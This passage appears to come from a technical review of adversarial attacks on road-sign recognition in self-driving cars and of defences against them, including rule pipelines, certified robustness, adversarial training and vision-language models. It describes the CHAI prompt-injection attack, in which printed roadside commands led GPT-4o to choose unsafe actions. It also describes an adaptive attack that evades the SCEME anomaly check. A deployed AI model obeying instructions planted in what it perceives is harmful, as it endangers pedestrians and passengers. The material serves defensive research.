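Suppose stickers make the main classifier classify a stop sign as a 50 km/h limit, while the border models still detect an octagon and no circle. This simplified example considers only these two labels, leaves out the constants, and uses invented weights of 2 for the main classifier and 1.5 for each of three rules.

| Statement | Score if the label is "stop" | Score if the label is "50" |
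|---|---|---|
| The label agrees with the main classifier | 0 | 2 |
| An octagon means a stop sign | 1.5 | 0 |
| A stop sign has an octagonal border | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A 50 sign has a round border | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The probability of "stop" is e^4.5 / (e^4.5 + e^3.5), or about 73%, so the octagon overrules the main classifier.

The result depends on the weights. If the main classifier had a weight of 4, "50" would win by 5.5 to 4.5. Training only on clean pictures would produce this kind of imbalance, because the main classifier is almost never wrong on them. Gürel and colleagues therefore randomly flipped its answers in part of the training data. The larger that part, the less weight the pipeline gives the main classifier.

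The result also depends on the octagon model. If the stickers make that model output "no" as well, the first rule no longer favours either label and the second counts against "stop". The totals become 3 for "stop" and 5 for "50", and the pipeline assigns 88% probability to the wrong label, "50".

### How the pipeline did against attacks

The table compares GTSRB-CNN alone with the whole pipeline. The pixel attacks limit how far each colour value may shift on a scale of 0 to 255. In the fog and snow attacks, a computer shapes the simulated weather to cause errors.

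| Test pictures | Classifier alone | Whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Stop signs with Eykholt's stickers | 5% | 87.5% |
| Pixel attack, shifts up to 4 | 67.3% | 85.4% |
| Pixel attack, shifts up to 8 | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| Pixel attack, shifts up to 16 | 13.5% | 48.9% |
| Pixel attack, shifts up to 32 | 3.6% | 26.1% |
| Fog attack, stronger version | 34.2% | 62.8% |
| Snow attack, stronger version | 24.5% | 53.2% |
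| Low contrast, no attacker | 57.6% | 72.4% |

The pipeline lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by about one percentage point but raises it by much more on attacked ones. It can also recover some of the ordinary accuracy lost through adversarial training. The version of the main classifier with the most adversarial training labelled only 74.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the pipeline raised this to 91.5%.

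The sticker result is the most striking, but it covers only 40 pictures of stop signs, of which the pipeline got 35 right. The stickers were added digitally, so the test left out the effects of distance and lighting on them. They also covered only the face of the sign and left the border intact, which is the case these rules handle best.

Gürel and colleagues tried 11 settings for the share of flipped answers and reported the best one for each kind of attack. A car maker can't do that, because it doesn't know which attack is coming. Gürel and colleagues also report that the pipeline consistently beat the classifiers alone with the setting fixed at one half, so picking the best setting probably enlarges the gain but doesn't account for all of it.

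These tests also don't show how well the pipeline withstands an attacker who targets all of it. Some of its parts, such as GrabCut, have no usable gradients, so the researchers computed their white-box attacks against the main classifier alone. In a separate test, they trained a substitute network to imitate the whole pipeline and attacked the substitute. With shifts up to 16, the pipeline's accuracy was 56.1% under this attack and 48.9% under the white-box attack on the main classifier, so the substitute attack was too weak to reveal much about the worst case.

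The rules also can't help much where signs have few redundant cues. A strip of tape that lengthens one stroke of a 3, as in McAfee's test, leaves the border unchanged and shows up in the tracing of the digits. Only the digit model could catch the change, and it would receive the same altered digit as the main classifier. The preventative rule for stop signs should help against DiffSign posters that lack the octagon, but Gürel and colleagues tested only pictures of real signs.

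### Guarantees

A certified classifier has a radius for each picture, and no attack can alter the classifier's answer with a change smaller than that radius. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) sought such a guarantee for a whole pipeline of networks and rules, and *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to larger problems.

Their method relies on randomised smoothing. The pipeline labels many copies of a picture, each with different random noise added, and gives the most frequent answer. If that answer has probability *p*₁, the runner-up has *p*₂, and the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the radius is

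*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With *σ* = 0.25 and probabilities of 95% and 5%, *R* is 0.125 × (1.645 + 1.645), or about 0.41. Because the noise is added to the pipeline's input and the guarantee applies to its final label, the guarantee covers changes aimed at every network in the pipeline at once. It doesn't depend on the auxiliary models failing independently.

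Exact calculation takes too long when there are many rules, because the number of combinations of answers grows exponentially. CARE trains another network to approximate it, and the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of rules.

On German road signs, the share of pictures with a correct label and a radius of at least 0.4 rose from 83.3% for the best earlier method to 84.4%. The gain was far larger on other tasks. On animal photographs, with rules such as "pandas are furry", the share rose from 36.0% to 61.8% at a radius of 2.0. On images of words, with rules about which letters go where, it rose from 24.8% to 73.6% at a radius of 0.5. The gain on signs may be smaller because the main classifier already uses most of the information in the rules on shape and content.

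A certified radius of 0.4 is also far smaller than the change a sticker makes, so the guarantee covers faint noise but not tape or graffiti. The radius limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes, usually with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. On a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a sticker covering 5% of the area changes about 51 pixels. If each of their three colour values changes by 0.5, the total is √(51 × 3 × 0.25), or about 6.2, roughly 15 times the certified radius.

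*COLEP* (2024) combines networks and rules to produce a certified set of possible labels instead of a single label. A set containing both "stop" and "50" shows that the sign's label is uncertain, but the car's software still has to determine whether to brake.

### Changing the signs

European warning signs share a red triangle and differ mainly in the symbol inside it, so a check on the border can't tell them apart. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, propose changing the signs. They kept each sign's outer shape and looked for symbols and symbol colours that make a network harder to fool. In their formula,

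min over *S* and *F* of E[ max over *δ* of *J*( *F*(*x* + *δ*), *y* ) ]

*S* is the design standard, *F* the network, *x* a picture of a sign made to that standard, *y* its correct label and *J* the network's error. The inner part finds the most damaging change *δ* the attacker may make. The outer part picks the standard and the network that keep the resulting error low on average. Ordinary adversarial training solves the same problem with the sign design held fixed.

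To choose the symbols, the researchers collected five alternative drawings from the internet for each of seven signs, among them road works, children and no overtaking. They trained networks with each drawing and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy under attack. Then they gave each symbol a random colour and adjusted the colours one sign at a time, in small steps that lowered the network's error on attacked pictures, while the network continued training. All the pictures were synthetic, made by placing symbols on photographed Austrian signs and adding blur, noise and poor light.

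The table shows the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack, on the existing signs and the new ones. The patch attack places four squares that together cover about 5% of the picture.

| Network and attack | Existing signs | Redesigned signs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pixel shifts up to 8 | 49.3% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, patches | 67.5% | 83.9% |
| MobileNet, pixel shifts up to 8 | 28.1% | 60.6% |
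| MobileNet, patches | 45.3% | 69.9% |

Accuracy on unattacked pictures also rose, with ResNet-18 going from 87.8% to 93.5% in the pixel setting and from 95.8% to 97.1% in the patch setting. The researchers developed a separate set of signs for each kind of attack, so no single design has to withstand both. The patches were digital, like the stickers in Gürel's test.

Most of the gain came from colour. The search pushed the colours towards the extremes of what a screen can show, such as pure red or pure blue. Apart from white, there are seven such extremes, enough for each of the seven signs to have its own. The full German set has 43 classes, so many signs would have to share a colour and the gain might shrink. Colour alone doesn't explain the whole gain, though, because assigning the seven extreme colours at random worked less well than the search.

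Using colour as the distinguishing cue also carries a risk that Shua and colleagues didn't test. Paint fades, street lamps tint what they light, and Hosseini and Poovendran defeated networks by changing colour alone. Colour-blind drivers would gain little from the new cue and might find some symbols harder to see. Shua and colleagues list colour blindness as a question for later work.

The researchers also tested whether people could read the new signs. Each of 118 online participants saw 14 pictures in one of three designs and chose among seven meanings. After the researchers dropped ten people with unusually low scores, the average was 94% correct for the existing signs, 93% for the design against patches and 90% for the design against pixel changes. Only the drop to 90% was statistically significant. But participants studied a legend first and had no time limit, and dropping the lowest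 scorers could hide a design that badly confuses a few people. The study shows that people can learn the new signs quickly, but not that a driver who meets one without warning will understand it at speed.

Shua and colleagues say that the method isn't ready for use, and suggest that it may face fewer economic and policy obstacles with licence plates than with road signs. The obstacles for road signs are considerable, because states that follow the 1968 Convention would have to agree on new symbols, and old and new signs would stand side by side for years. During that time the network would have to read both, so an attacker could choose to attack an old one.

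### Objects that belong together

A vision system can check a sign against its surroundings without requiring new signs. If a network reports a speed limit at a junction where a stop sign would be expected, something may be wrong. Li and colleagues built a general version of this check, called SCEME, in 2020. For each object that the detector Faster R-CNN reports, SCEME summarises how the object relates to the other objects, the background and the scene. A small network trained to compress and rebuild the usual summaries for that type of object then processes the summary. The network rebuilds unusual summaries poorly, so a large error raises an alarm.

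SCEME separated attacked pictures from clean ones very well in its first tests. In late 2021, Yin, Li and colleagues, in *ADC*, showed that an attacker who knows about the check can usually get past it. Four of the researchers had helped to build SCEME. Their adaptive attack has three steps:

1. It alters the picture until the detector gives the chosen object the wrong label.
2. It works out which summaries would look normal to the check, given that wrong label.
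3. It alters the picture further until the detector produces both the wrong label and those summaries.

In one example, the attack made the detector label a car as a television and the car park behind it as a table, so both labels were wrong but consistent with each other.

Yin and colleagues report how often an attack fooled the detector and how many of those successes escaped the check. Multiplying the two gives the share of all attempts that did both. On COCO photographs the results are:

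| Aim of the attack | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 11% | 73% |
| Hide an object | 11% | 69% |
| Make a false object appear | 15% | 57% |

The attacker didn't need access to the defender's networks. On another photo collection, attacks computed on the researchers' own copy of the system, trained on different pictures, evaded the check about as often.

An attacker using stickers has less freedom than these attacks, which could slightly change every pixel, including the background. When the researchers confined the changes to the target object, the combined success rate on that other collection fell from 80% to 59% for wrong labels and from 66% to 33% for false objects. It fell only from 86% to 79% for hiding objects, probably because an object's absence seldom looks out of place. The attack also succeeded less often in pictures with more objects, and street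 scenes have many. A context check might therefore still be of some use against false roadside signs, but neither SCEME nor the attack on it was tested on driving scenes.

False alarms are a serious obstacle. Yin and colleagues set the check to flag 10% of clean pictures. At ten frames per second, a car would get about one false alarm every second. Setting the check to flag fewer pictures would also let more attacks through. Roadworks also put real signs where none normally stand, and software that distrusts them would make the Phoenix ramp closures harder to handle.

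### Moving as a fixed object moves

Earlier work cited by Yin and colleagues includes a 2019 method by Jia and colleagues that checks video for frames whose label differs from those of neighbouring frames. This method suits attacks that alter a video file frame by frame. A printed sign is the same object in every frame, and an effective one is misread the same way in nearly all of them, which leaves few mismatches to detect. ShapeShifter's posters, for example, hid the stop sign for almost all of each drive.

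Geometry gives a stronger test. Suppose a sign's width in the image grows from *s*₁ to *s*₂ pixels while the car drives a distance *d* straight towards it. If the sign stands still, its distance at the start was

*D* = *d* · *s*₂ / (*s*₂ − *s*₁)

and its real width is *s*₁ · *D* / *f*, where *f* is again the focal length in pixels. If the image grows from 20 to 40 pixels over 50 metres, the sign was 100 metres away. With a focal length of 2,700 pixels it is 74 centimetres wide, about right for a stop sign.

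A stop sign printed on the back of a van that keeps pace with the car doesn't grow in the camera image, so it can't be a fixed sign. The same reasoning would have ruled out the lorry full of traffic lights. The estimated size of a sign inside an advertisement would often be too large or too small. The check takes little computation, but small measurement errors matter at long range. If the detector measures the first width as 21 pixels, the estimate becomes 82 centimetres, so the software has to either accept a wide range of sizes or reject real signs.

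A full-size poster on a post and a real sign with stickers on it both move through the camera image exactly as an unaltered sign does, because they are fixed objects of the right size. The check also can't measure a hidden sign, because the detector has drawn no box around it.

### Checks that fail together

Adding checks helps to the extent that they fail on different pictures. Gürel and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their theory, where the models' errors are independent once the true label and the presence of an attack are given. In a simplified case, each auxiliary model raises its signal with probability *α* when it should and *ε* when it shouldn't, and there are *n* models of each kind. The pipeline's accuracy is then at least

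1 − exp(−2*n*(*α* − *ε*)²)

even if the main classifier is wrong on every attacked picture. With *α* = 0.8, *ε* = 0.2 and *n* = 5, that is about 97%. If all the models made their mistakes on the same pictures, five would be worth no more than one, and accuracy would stay at 80%.

The experiments suggest that the main classifier and the auxiliary models share some of their errors. The pixel attacks in the earlier table targeted only the main classifier, yet with shifts up to 32 the whole pipeline was right on just 26% of the pictures, so the auxiliary models must have been wrong on many of them too. Nearly all the auxiliary models have the same architecture as the main classifier and were trained on the same photographs, conditions under which attacks tend to transfer. Any independence they have probably comes from GrabCut and the edge filter, which remove most of the altered pixels before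 the images reach the networks. Relying on shape is not safe either, since the outline attack of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues worked well on detectors.

There is still a good argument for using these defences against roadside attacks. To defeat an octagon check, an attacker has to alter the sign's outline as well as its face, and drivers rely on the outline too. Each added cue leaves fewer changes that would fool the car but not people. The argument is strongest for cues that a program can measure without a learned network, such as the width of a box, and weakest for a second network that reads the same digits.

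An attacker can also exploit software that ignores any stop sign that fails a check. Making a real sign look suspicious would get it ignored, and may be easier than making a network misread it. For a stop sign, slowing down is the safer response to a conflict, as in Waymo's fix for construction zones. But if a car slows at every conflict, an attacker who wants to stop it with a false sign can at least slow it down.

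## Defences that change the training or the model

Rule-based checks examine the sign-reading network's output without changing the network. Engineers can also change the network, either by training it on adversarial images or by drawing on a model trained on both text and images.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the ordinary problem of training a network. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, write the combination as

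min over *θ* of E[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*( *f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y* ) ]

This is the formula that Shua and colleagues used to redesign signs, except that here the signs stay as they are and only the weights *θ* of the network *f* can change. Training adjusts them to keep the worst-case error *L* low on average.

Finding the exact worst-case change to each training picture would take far too long, so the computer approximates it with a few steps of the classical gradient attack. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error on the altered picture. Wu and colleagues used seven steps in their stop-sign tests, which makes training take roughly eight times as much computation as usual. The finished network is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

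Adversarial training only approximates the worst case, so an attacker who computes for longer may find a worse one. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with computed patches in random places. The network mislabelled 18.1% of the test pictures when they attacked it with patches computed in 100 steps, and 57.2% when they used 1,000 steps. Testing with only 100 steps would have made the network look fairly robust.

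### Why the protection stops at small changes

The formula covers only pictures within the budget *ε*, which is usually about 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. A shadow that darkens a pixel from 200 to 120 shifts it by 80, ten times that budget. A white sticker on a red sign shifts the green and blue amounts of each pixel it covers by about 200. A change of hue can be nearly as large, and it affects every coloured pixel. Hosseini and Poovendran used such changes to defeat an adversarially trained network. The training includes no examples like these, so it gives no reason to expect the network to classify them correctly.

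Wu and colleagues tested this by digitally adding Eykholt and colleagues' stickers to 40 pictures of stop signs. Most adversarially trained networks did little better than an ordinary one, and even the best was less than 50% accurate against the stronger versions of the attack. Randomised smoothing, the method behind CARE's guarantees, stayed slightly over 60% accurate. The adversarially trained networks did much better against the small pixel changes they had trained on, so their training had worked but carried over poorly to the stickers.

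The obvious remedy is to change the inner part of the formula. Wu and colleagues let the simulated attacker place one rectangle with any pattern anywhere in the picture. Networks trained this way were much more robust to stickers than those trained on small pixel changes. Rao and colleagues also moved the patch during the computation, a few pixels at a time, in the direction that raised the error most.

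However, they kept the patch out of the central 10 by 10 pixels so that it wouldn't cover the part people need to recognise the object. This is sensible for a training set, but it makes the defender's task easier than it would be in practice, because someone who wants to change a digit will put the tape on the digit. Training on patches also doesn't directly address shadows or colour shifts, so the defender still has to guess the kind of attack in advance.

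### What the training costs on ordinary signs

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, measured how adversarial training affects accuracy on German road signs. It raised a YOLOv5 classifier's accuracy on signs with computed shadows from 56% to 69%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered signs from 95% to 74%. For ViT-small, a transformer, accuracy rose from 23% to 60% on shadowed signs and fell from 96% to 68% on unaltered signs.

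The YOLOv5 classifier gained 13 points of accuracy on attacked signs and lost 21 on ordinary ones, so it would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 60% of the signs it classified were under attack. For ViT-small the break-even point is about 43%. The share of attacked signs on real roads is far below either figure, and a network that misreads a quarter of ordinary signs is unusable however well it resists shadows.

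Part of the loss in accuracy probably comes from faint edges. Suppose a sign in poor light has digits with a pixel value of 60 on a background of 85. With a budget of 16, the attacker can lighten the digits and darken the background until the edge disappears. The network is then trained to give the correct label to a picture without that edge, which teaches it to give little weight to faint edges. The problem grows with the budget. When Wu and colleagues raised the budget in stages to 32, the network mislabelled over 90% of unaltered signs.

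Patch training seems to avoid this loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Rao and colleagues' patch-trained networks mislabelled between 2.1% and 2.7% of unaltered German signs, compared with 2.7% after ordinary training. A patch covers only part of the sign, so the network can learn to use the rest. Half of each training batch also consisted of unaltered pictures.

### Vision-language models as sign readers

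A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. MohajerAnsari and colleagues further trained six such models, including LLaVA, Qwen-VL and NVILA, on three driving tasks: naming a German road sign, choosing a steering direction from a picture of the road, and finding a vehicle and giving its position. Before this training, the best of the six named only 31% of the signs correctly. Afterwards, the six models named between 88% and 99% correctly.

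Each task had its own attack, with computed shadows on the signs, a dirt-like patch on the road designed to mislead lane-keeping software, and computed camouflage on the vehicles. The road and vehicle pictures came from the simulator CARLA. None of the networks was trained on attacked pictures. The table shows accuracy before and after each attack, with the six vision-language models averaged.

| Task | Conventional networks | Vision-language models |
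|---|---|---|
| Naming signs | 95% → 56% (YOLOv5), 96% → 23% (ViT-small) | 95% → 83% |
| Choosing a direction | 91% → 51% | 95% → 87% |
| Finding vehicles | 97% → 62% | 95% → 90% |

MohajerAnsari and colleagues summarise the result as a fall of 33% to 74% for conventional networks and under 8% on average for the new models. This slightly understates the fall for the new models, which in their own results averages 8.7 percentage points over all six models and three tasks, and 12.7 for signs alone. Their introduction also puts NVILA at about 98% under attack, but the results table gives 86% for the version trained only on signs and 91% for the version trained on all three tasks. The gap between the two kinds of network is still large.

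MohajerAnsari and colleagues used three attacks that other researchers had designed to fool conventional networks, and they describe no attack computed against a vision-language model. Their experiment shows that attacks meant for one kind of network work poorly on another. It doesn't show that vision-language models are "inherently robust", as the paper's title suggests, because that would require testing them against an adaptive attack.

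Speed is a practical obstacle. LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds per answer on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, and a car moving at 30 metres per second covers about 26 metres in that time. The perception software in a car typically has to respond within 100 milliseconds. NVILA, released in late 2024, took 80 milliseconds on the same kind of task, but a car's computer is much weaker than an A100. Storing LLaVA's numbers at lower precision, which usually reduces the computing resources a model needs, slowed it to 2.2 seconds with 8 bits and 11.7 seconds with 4.

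One model trained for all three tasks needs a third of the storage of three separate models and has similar accuracy, but NVILA still takes up 15 gigabytes. MohajerAnsari and colleagues propose running such a model alongside the existing software, so the planner would receive two readings of each sign and need a rule for when they disagree.

### Written descriptions as a training aid

LAMDA avoids the running-time problem by using language only during training. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) start from an ordinary sign classifier and add two kinds of text about each class of sign. NVILA writes short descriptions of the training pictures, such as "White sign, red border, number 50", and the researchers supply class names, such as "speed limit 50". OpenCLIP, an openly available version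 of CLIP, turns each text into a list of numbers. Averaging the lists for each class, separately for descriptions and names, gives one description prototype and one name prototype, which stay fixed during training.

During training, a small extra network called an adapter converts the classifier's internal features for a picture into a list of the same length. The total error is

*L* = CE(*o*, *y*) + *λ* · CE(*S*, *y*) + *μ* · BCE(*o*/*τ*ₛ, *q*)

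The first term is the usual classification error, computed from the network's scores *o* and the correct label *y*. It is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability.

The second term does the same with *S*, which measures how closely the picture's features point in the direction of each description prototype, divided by a temperature *τ*. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 for the correct description and 0.6 for the only alternative, and the temperature is 0.1. The scores are then 8 and 6, so the correct class gets a probability of e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶), or about 88%. If the picture matched both descriptions equally well, the probability would be 50% and the error larger, so training moves the features towards the correct description.

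The third term compares the network's scores, scaled by *τ*ₛ, with soft targets *q*, which are higher for classes with similar names. A picture of a 50 sign therefore gets a higher target for "speed limit 80" than for "no entry". This makes sense if the aim is to keep mistakes mild, but for speed limits it could work against the defence, because these are the labels an attacker would most like to confuse.

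After training, the engineers discard the adapter and the prototypes. This leaves an ordinary classifier that has no added running time and was trained without adversarial inputs.

The table gives the percentage accuracy after ordinary training and after LAMDA. The attacks used computed shadows, computed light such as a reflection or headlight beam, and the printable stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, applied digitally here.

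| Pictures | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, unaltered | 96.0 → 99.99 | 96.1 → 99.99 | 99.5 → 99.99 | 99.0 → 99.99 |
| German, shadow | 61.4 → 73.9 | 56.7 → 65.9 | 71.1 → 74.4 | 68.1 → 76.3 |
| German, light | 75.8 → 79.4 | 73.8 → 76.1 | 75.6 → 76.6 | 71.1 → 75.4 |
| German, stickers | 50.4 → 54.8 | 55.3 → 60.4 | 66.9 → 69.1 | 58.9 → 60.8 |
| American, unaltered | 99.3 → 99.1 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 98.7 → 99.6 | 98.9 → 99.8 |
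| American, shadow | 61.6 → 66.3 | 58.4 → 64.8 | 60.5 → 65.1 | 60.2 → 70.3 |
| American, light | 48.4 → 50.9 | 42.3 → 55.5 | 40.8 → 52.1 | 43.3 → 44.7 |
| American, stickers | 51.5 → 55.1 | 56.8 → 64.6 | 53.0 → 55.1 | 43.6 → 46.5 |

LAMDA improved accuracy in all 24 combinations of attack, network and data set, by about five percentage points on average. The networks still misread between a fifth and more than half of the attacked signs. On unaltered German signs, four quite different networks all reach 99.99% accuracy, or one error in 10,000 pictures. This is surprisingly good and deserves an independent check.

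Each of the nine other defences in the comparison, such as compressing or blurring the picture first, made at least one combination worse. Some beat LAMDA in individual cases. JPEG compression, for example, improved ResNet-18's accuracy on German signs with stickers by 8.7 points, compared with LAMDA's 4.4. MohajerAnsari and colleagues left out adversarial training because all the methods had to train only on unaltered pictures.

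The content of the text seems to matter. Training with the sign texts gave ResNet-18 12.5 points higher accuracy on shadowed German signs than ordinary training did, but when the researchers replaced them with irrelevant texts, accuracy was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training. Descriptions alone added 3.0 points in the same test and names alone added 4.9, so the two together added more than the sum of their separate gains.

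In a small physical test, the researchers photographed a real 35 mph sign with two printed bars covering about 19% of its face. They took photographs from four distances and gave them to the four networks. The networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases after ordinary training and in 12 of 16 after LAMDA. This is weak evidence because the 16 cases come from only four photographs. The greatest distance was 4.6 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second.

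In the large comparison, MohajerAnsari and colleagues computed the attacks against two fixed classifiers rather than the networks they were defending. The results therefore measure resistance to transferred attacks, and they leave adaptive attackers to future work.

### Signs that give instructions

A model that can read text on a sign may also follow it. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, exploited this by putting short commands on signs in the camera's view. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model will process. The earlier attacks caused a network to misread something, but here the model reads the words correctly and follows a command that most drivers would ignore, such as a roadside board telling them to drive on while pedestrians are crossing.

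The attack is black-box. A language model proposes phrases, the researchers' software tests them on the target model, and the language model uses the results to propose more. A second search tries combinations of phrase and colours, keeps the most successful and looks for better ones near them. It scores each combination on many pictures, so the final sign doesn't depend on one view.

For the driving test, Burbano and colleagues digitally added signs to recorded street pictures and used the questions from DriveLM, a research system that reasons about a scene step by step before choosing an action. They put these questions to two general models with no special training for driving, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL. GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen action in 81.8% of cases and InternVL in 54.7%.

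On pictures that the search hadn't used, the rates were 81.9% for GPT-4o and 51.3% for InternVL. But InternVL also chose the attacker's action in 33.1% of these pictures when there was no sign, compared with 2.1% for GPT-4o. The sign therefore added about 80 points for GPT-4o but only about 18 for InternVL. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If that is right, this weakness could grow as models get better at reading, unless their developers also train them to ignore such text.

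Wording and colour both mattered. In a separate comparison covering only attacks meant to make the car proceed, the full method succeeded against GPT-4o 84% of the time. The rate was 58% for a random phrase from the list with tuned colours, and 66% with plain colours. In one example, GPT-4o answered that the car should stop for pedestrians when a sign had its original colours, but proceed when the same word appeared in different ones. The attack also worked in Chinese and Spanish, so people nearby might not understand the sign.

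Burbano and colleagues then printed signs and tested them with a small robot car whose path was blocked by another vehicle. GPT-4o's answer was to drive on in 88% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 93% with the sign beside it, compared with 4% without a sign. For InternVL, the rates were 54%, 42% and 17%. One of GPT-4o's written answers mentioned a possible collision and then cited the sign as a reason to proceed.

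The Decoder's headline, *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, goes further than these experiments, none of which used a full-size car or a model trained for driving. GPT-4o also dates from 2024. But the underlying problem remains. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December that developers can probably never rule out prompt injection completely.

The driving-trained models of MohajerAnsari and colleagues may be less exposed, at least when they only name signs, because an instruction can't make the car turn if the model can output only sign names. Neither group tested this. Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering text out of the picture, training models to ignore it, or adapting existing guarantees for patches. They also point out that ignoring text altogether has a drawback, because road workers hold up signs that a car must obey. A car on a public street can't check everyone's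 authority, so the software has to judge whether an instruction fits the situation.

### Patches that work on several driving models

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, computed attacks against models built for driving, testing Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD in CARLA. The attacks were patterns containing no instruction, displayed on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing or on a motorway billboard. The bus shelter pattern was meant to make the model recommend accelerating, and the billboard pattern to make it recommend turning right, towards a barrier.

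Creating each pattern took about 6,000 queries to one model. On that model, the pattern produced the unsafe recommendation in 72% to 86% of frames. On the two other models, which the researchers hadn't queried, it did so in 58% to 74%. Combining the answers of several models lowered the success rate by 8 to 15 points but left it at 58% to 64%, so a car maker would gain little by adding a second model of the same kind as a check.

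These rates come from five simulated drives per combination, with 8 to 12 frames each, and the researchers didn't print the patterns. Their explanation for the transfer is also doubtful. They argue that patterns carry over best between Dolphins and LeapVAD because the two models process images with related components. But in the crossing test, transfer succeeded in 62% and 65% of frames between those two, and in 69% and 72% between OmniDrive and LeapVAD. They base their claim on ratios, two of which don't follow their own formula.

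Three of the researchers also worked on the 2025 study that called vision-language models inherently robust. The two results are compatible if the earlier attacks failed mainly because they were designed for conventional networks. The tasks also differ, since naming a sign is simpler than recommending an action. Burbano and colleagues also found some robustness in their drone-landing tests, where a computed patch covering 5.5% of the picture fooled a LLaVA model only 10% of the time and one covering 64% fooled it 40% of the time. The weakness therefore varies with the model, the task and the way the attacker computes the patch, so a car maker would have to test its own system.

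### The defences side by side

The table compares the four approaches for sign reading. An attack counts as adaptive here if the researchers computed it against the defended network itself.

| Defence | Attacks covered | Accuracy on unaltered signs | Adaptive test | Use in a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on small pixel changes | Small pixel changes, with little help against stickers | 68–74%, down from 95–96% (2025 test) | Yes | No added time |
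| Adversarial training on patches | Patches and stickers | 97.3–97.9%, against 97.3% with ordinary training | Yes, with digital patches | No added time |
| Vision-language model trained on signs | Shadows, with falls of 8 to 16 points | 88–99% | None described | 80 ms at best, on a data-centre chip |
| LAMDA | Shadows, light and stickers, with gains of 1 to 13 points | 99.1–99.99% | No | No added time |

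LAMDA would be the easiest to adopt because it adds no computation while the car is driving and rarely lowers ordinary accuracy, but its gains are modest. The vision-language models lose less accuracy under shadows, but they are slow and may also be vulnerable to written instructions. Patch training has the best record against attackers who know the defence, though only for the kind of attack used in training. A car maker could combine it with LAMDA, since both change only the training, and could add rule-based checks to the finished network.

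The lack of adaptive tests matters most for the two newer methods, since it took such a test to expose the weakness of the context check SCEME. An adaptive test of LAMDA would be simple, because the trained network is an ordinary classifier with usable gradients and its code is public. Anyone could compute shadows and stickers directly against it and measure how much of the five-point gain remains.
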